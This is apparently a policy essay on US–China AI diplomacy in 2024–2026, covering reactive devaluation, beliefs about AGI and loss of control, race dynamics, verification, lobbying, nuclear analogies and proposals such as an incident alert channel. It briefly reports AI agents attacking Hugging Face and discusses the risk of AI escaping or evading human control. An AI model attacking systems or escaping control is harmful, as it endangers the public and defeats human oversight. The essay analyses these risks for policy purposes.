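People tend to think less of a proposal when an adversary makes it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In 1986 the psychologist Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Of those told that it came from Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent among those told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev. The respondents were passers-by rather than heads of government, but the result suggests that a believer in transformative AI might do better to let scientists or a third country propose the deal first.

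## Is unequal attention what has held up a bargain so far?

Unequal attention probably delayed the small agreements of 2026, but it doesn't explain why there has been no large one. Once Trump and Xi turned to the subject, they agreed on a dialogue and an alert channel. Neither government appears to have asked the other to hold back its most powerful AI, or to share it. So neither has had to explain a refusal, and the reasons there is no large agreement have to be inferred from what each government did and said about other things.

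### What attention explains

If attention were the main obstacle, agreements should follow a shock that makes both leaders pay attention to AI, and stall when either is busy with something else. The timing fits quite well. The Geneva talks of 2024 led to no second round, and in 2025 the two leaders barely mentioned AI to each other. Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face followed, and by September 2026 both governments had agreed to a dialogue and a channel.

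Unequal attention explains the size of the agreements less well. By September Trump was giving AI more time than Xi seemed to be, and he used some of it to argue against slowing down. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when he and Xi met at the White House, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. More attention from a president with that view would not have produced a deal to hold AI back.

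If the leaders looked hard at AI and still passed over AGI, their beliefs about AGI explain this better than a lack of time does. A defender of the attention theory could fairly reply that one year is short, and that the leaders were paying attention to hackers and a new name rather than to AGI.

### Which government is the doubter?

In 2024 it was reasonable to say that the American government believed in AGI and was trying to interest a Chinese government that didn't. That account is still the usual one, but by late 2026 it was wrong about how the two governments saw the danger and doubtful about how soon each expected AGI.

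| Belief | More doubtful in 2024 | More doubtful in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | China | Unclear, since neither leader has given a date |
| Advantage | China | Probably still China |
| Danger from loss of control | China | United States |
| Salience | China | China, though both pay more attention |

The American position on when AGI will arrive had changed before 2026. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Most of China's influential policy advisers also doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke in The Wire China. They saw today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

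In 2026, the two leaders' public positions on AI changed mainly on the question of danger. In July Xi spoke publicly of preventing loss of control, and in September Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Xi gave up little by saying this, and Chinese rules still don't require tests of whether an AI could escape, so the two governments are closer than their leaders' speeches suggest. Still, anyone who wants a bargain now has to persuade Washington at least as much as Beijing.

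### Fear of losing the race

In January 2025 Axios reported on private conversations with Biden's senior aides. They worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but calculated every move to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage, which does not list loss of control among their worries. On this account, Washington already believed that powerful AI was coming, but did not find AI itself as frightening as a Chinese victory.

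The Biden administration named evasion of human control as a risk in an executive order and sent technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks. The administration as a whole probably believed in the danger but ranked it below falling behind China. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some Americans said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. Evidence that AI is dangerous would do little to sway such officials unless they also came to fear a Chinese lead less.

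Trump's government seems to lack both beliefs, yet it is equally determined to win. This supports a simpler explanation, that both governments think they gain from competing. If so, they would accept measures that don't slow them down and avoid any that do. They did this from 2023 to 2026. The nuclear pledge, the dialogue and the alert channel left every laboratory free to continue its work. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very difficult.

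The two countries are competing for somewhat different things, however. Kyle Chan said on the Brookings podcast that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". If he is right, Beijing would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, so it is odd that it hasn't offered to. A likely reason is that any workable limit would apply to computing power or model abilities. China is behind in computing power, so it could expect such a limit to keep it behind.

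### Inspection and cheating

Arms-control specialists raise the obstacle of verification first. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong, and that states may refuse the monitoring a treaty would need. Better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, where inspectors would be unlikely to find it.

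The problems with verification are serious, but they haven't broken up any talks. If verification were the obstacle, negotiators would agree on a limit and then argue about inspectors. The two governments have never reached that stage. The one limit they did put in writing, on nuclear decisions, has no checks. Doubts about inspection may have discouraged more demanding proposals, but that is hard to show.

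Fear of cheating is easier to document on the American side. It was Vance's reason in 2025 for doubting that the United States could pause. When Dario Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. But if this fear were the only thing stopping the American government from pausing, it would offer to stop if China stopped too and let inspectors in. It has made no such offer, either because it expects China to refuse or because it doesn't want to stop. Trump's statements suggest that it doesn't want to stop.

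### Companies and voters

American companies were using China as an argument against domestic rules well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a campaign financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that help China. Transformer, which collects these cases, discloses that its main funder is a foundation that helped shape Biden's AI policy.

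*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which politicians give up rules at home in the name of the race. It argues that the same reasoning reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". There is much more evidence for the domestic claim than for the international one, because the lobbying was mostly about American law. The companies also disagree about China, with Nvidia arguing that America wins by selling its chips abroad and Anthropic arguing that it wins by withholding them.

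Company interests poorly explain what happened in September 2026. Amodei and Sam Altman, the industry's two best-known leaders, both slowed their companies' development that month, and Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Trump still saw little need to slow down, even though their decisions should have made it easier for him to agree if the industry had been the main obstacle.

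A politician who wants a bargain can also expect opposition at home. When Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation at a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. There is much less evidence about domestic pressure in China, where companies and ministries argue in private. But China's chipmakers gain from the rivalry, since Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's chips to protect them.

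### What each government thinks the other believes

The American idea that China is racing to build AGI predates most of the evidence for it. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. According to Transformer, one of the officials later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Seven years after Altman's warning, the congressional commission called for an American Manhattan Project, again without evidence of a Chinese one.

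A mistake of this kind could make Washington more or less willing to strike a deal. An American who thinks China is close behind has more to gain from a deal that stops both countries. But that American is also likely to expect China to cheat, and to see Xi's talk of human control as a cover. American officials and commissioners have mostly drawn the second conclusion. Trump and Bessent, however, say that China is far behind, which is a reason to see little need for a deal.

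There is also suspicion in China that American talk of safety may be a means of keeping the country behind. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces the idea of controlling AI by controlling chips to safety researchers, who were concerned about misuse by anyone. The focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and in October 2022 Washington turned the idea into export controls. Triolo argues that this policy has blocked an international safety regime, because no set of guardrails will work worldwide without China.

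Chinese officials have other grounds for suspicion. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. Washington also put the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist, although the academy's leaders had signed the scientists' red lines against dangerous AI. In his Shanghai keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi complained about overstretched national security in the same paragraph where he called for human control, so he may well see the two as one subject.

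The suspicion is about half right. Jake Sullivan said openly in 2022 that he wanted as large a lead as possible in chips, which is enough to explain the controls without hidden motives. That doesn't make American worries about safety fake, since many of the people who hold them also want limits on American companies. But Bessent makes it hard for Beijing to distinguish concern about safety from the desire for a lead. Before he led the AI talks with China, he wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation except the United States set the global standard.

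Discussing incident alerts separately from chip controls seems to help. At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation protested about chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip controls out of their discussion of incident alerts in New York in September 2026. When she wrote on 21 September, Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposed alert channel, but five days later both governments listed it among their results. Mythos had also alarmed Beijing since Geneva, so separating the subjects may be only part of the reason.

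Triolo fears a much worse outcome than missed agreements. He writes that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. Either government might also consider attacking the other's data centres. These dangers depend on Chinese leaders believing that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. Triolo thinks they know of that idea but probably haven't thought it through. An American campaign to convince Beijing that AGI is near and decisive could therefore make conflict more likely.

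### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). A race between countries needs at least two trying to win, and he sees only American companies racing, mostly against each other. He fears the story will be self-fulfilling, because China's leaders may decide to race if they hear often enough that the US already is.

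There is a little direct evidence of how this could work. In July 2025 Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out, whose opening line was about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. On the Brookings podcast, David Edelman raised the related possibility that American restrictions had strengthened nationalists in Beijing who wanted to make everything at home, though he added that we may never know.

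Others think the race is real. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The LessWrong post *counter considerations on ai arms races* says advocates of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did. Edelman takes a position between the two. He thinks race talk is mostly an after-the-fact justification in Washington but is "more baked into the dynamic in China", which is nearly the reverse of Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

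There are fewer sceptics than there seem to be. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China, and Transformer based much of its account on a paper he co-wrote. Rendall's two co-authors had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no such race was under way.

The idea of a self-fulfilling race is also hard to disprove. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a set of Cambridge essays which argue that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself true. This is hard to test because either outcome fits it: if China doesn't race, the framing was false, and if China does, the framing caused the race. A fairer test is whether Chinese policy changed after the American talk of a race, and in the way we would expect if that talk had caused the change.

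By that test, Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear has only partly come true. After three years of American talk about AGI, China's new Five-Year Plan promised only to "explore" it, and the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power. China sped up its effort to make its own chips, but in response to export controls rather than speeches, and Xi had been asking for control of core technologies since 2018. American actions have probably done more than American rhetoric to make the rivalry real. Softer language would help Chinese advocates of guardrails, but it wouldn't remove Beijing's main grievance.

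### The nuclear model

Many proposed bargains borrow from nuclear arms control. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison recommended its methods for AI in 2023, and the UN Secretary-General called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject the comparison in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025). They think the comparison contains two errors.

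The first error is to group AI with nuclear technology because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, which doesn't show that the two resemble each other. Nuclear weapons come from secret laboratories and need scarce materials such as uranium, while AI spreads through open code and has uses that nobody can list in advance. Su and Jia say that nuclear regulators face unequal information, in that they know what the danger is but not where it is. For AI, Su and Jia describe "shared ignorance" (共同无知), in which neither regulators nor developers can foresee what the danger will be.

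The second error is to treat the United States and China as if they were Cold War superpowers. The American and Chinese economies depend on each other, other countries matter more than they did during the Cold War, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Washington and Moscow into cooperating. Su and Jia add that a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation might encourage latecomers to rush ahead before the rules took effect. They also accuse American hawks of deliberately using the Cold War comparison to mobilise support for a hard line on China.

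Su and Jia's argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, which no inspector can recall. It is weaker for training the most advanced models, which takes huge numbers of scarce chips in large buildings and so looks rather more like enriching uranium than they allow. They also wrote before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, when they could say that AI had not yet had its great crisis. The attack helped put AI on the agenda of two presidents, though it was less serious than the Cuban missile crisis.

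Su and Jia prefer to compare AI with electricity, the internet or food safety, and want public discussion to focus less on superintelligence and doomsday. Countries don't negotiate treaties to hold back electricity, so Su and Jia's objection to nuclear-style bargains is partly a disagreement about what AI will become. An American who expects superintelligence won't find it persuasive. Su and Jia are academics rather than officials, but American negotiators who propose a nuclear-style treaty should expect to hear these objections.

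### Proposals for governments that disagree

Some proposals require much less agreement about AGI, and the alert channel is the furthest advanced of these. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That would require a government to tell its main rival about failures at its own companies. The company would have a reason to hide an embarrassing failure, and the government would have a reason to hide what the model could do. The two sides have yet to announce a threshold for alerts or staff for the channel, but settling those may be easier than getting either side to disclose its failures.

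The channel may also involve the wrong officials for handling incidents that could start a war. Edelman worries about a downed plane, or a malfunctioning anti-aircraft system that uses some AI, when nobody can explain to the other side what happened. Trade and finance officials negotiated the channel, and neither government has said its armed forces will use it.

Narrow military rules come next. The nuclear pledge of 2024 is the only one in writing, and keeping it may be harder than agreeing to it was. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and think a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to do the same. The only source for a wider rule on military AI is Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit. Neither rule would affect who builds the most powerful AI.

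In theory, the commitments best suited to unequal belief are those that take effect only when a model passes a capability test, because a government that doubts such a model is coming can sign without expecting to have to act. The two governments do not appear to have tried one. They would first need a test that both trusted, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent said he expected in November would be a start. Hacking is the obvious subject, because both governments already fear it. But the American test for dangerous hacking ability is classified, so Chinese officials couldn't check the result, and sharing the test would reveal what American agencies look for.

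Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods of aligning AI, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This would need no treaty. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Su and Jia's criticism of nuclear precedents doesn't apply to this one, since it depends on neither inspectors nor scarce materials. Neither government has announced such a transfer. Washington would have to be sure that the methods didn't also help China build better models. Chinese laboratories would also have to want to use them, and Alvin Graylin found that they gave loss of control almost no priority.
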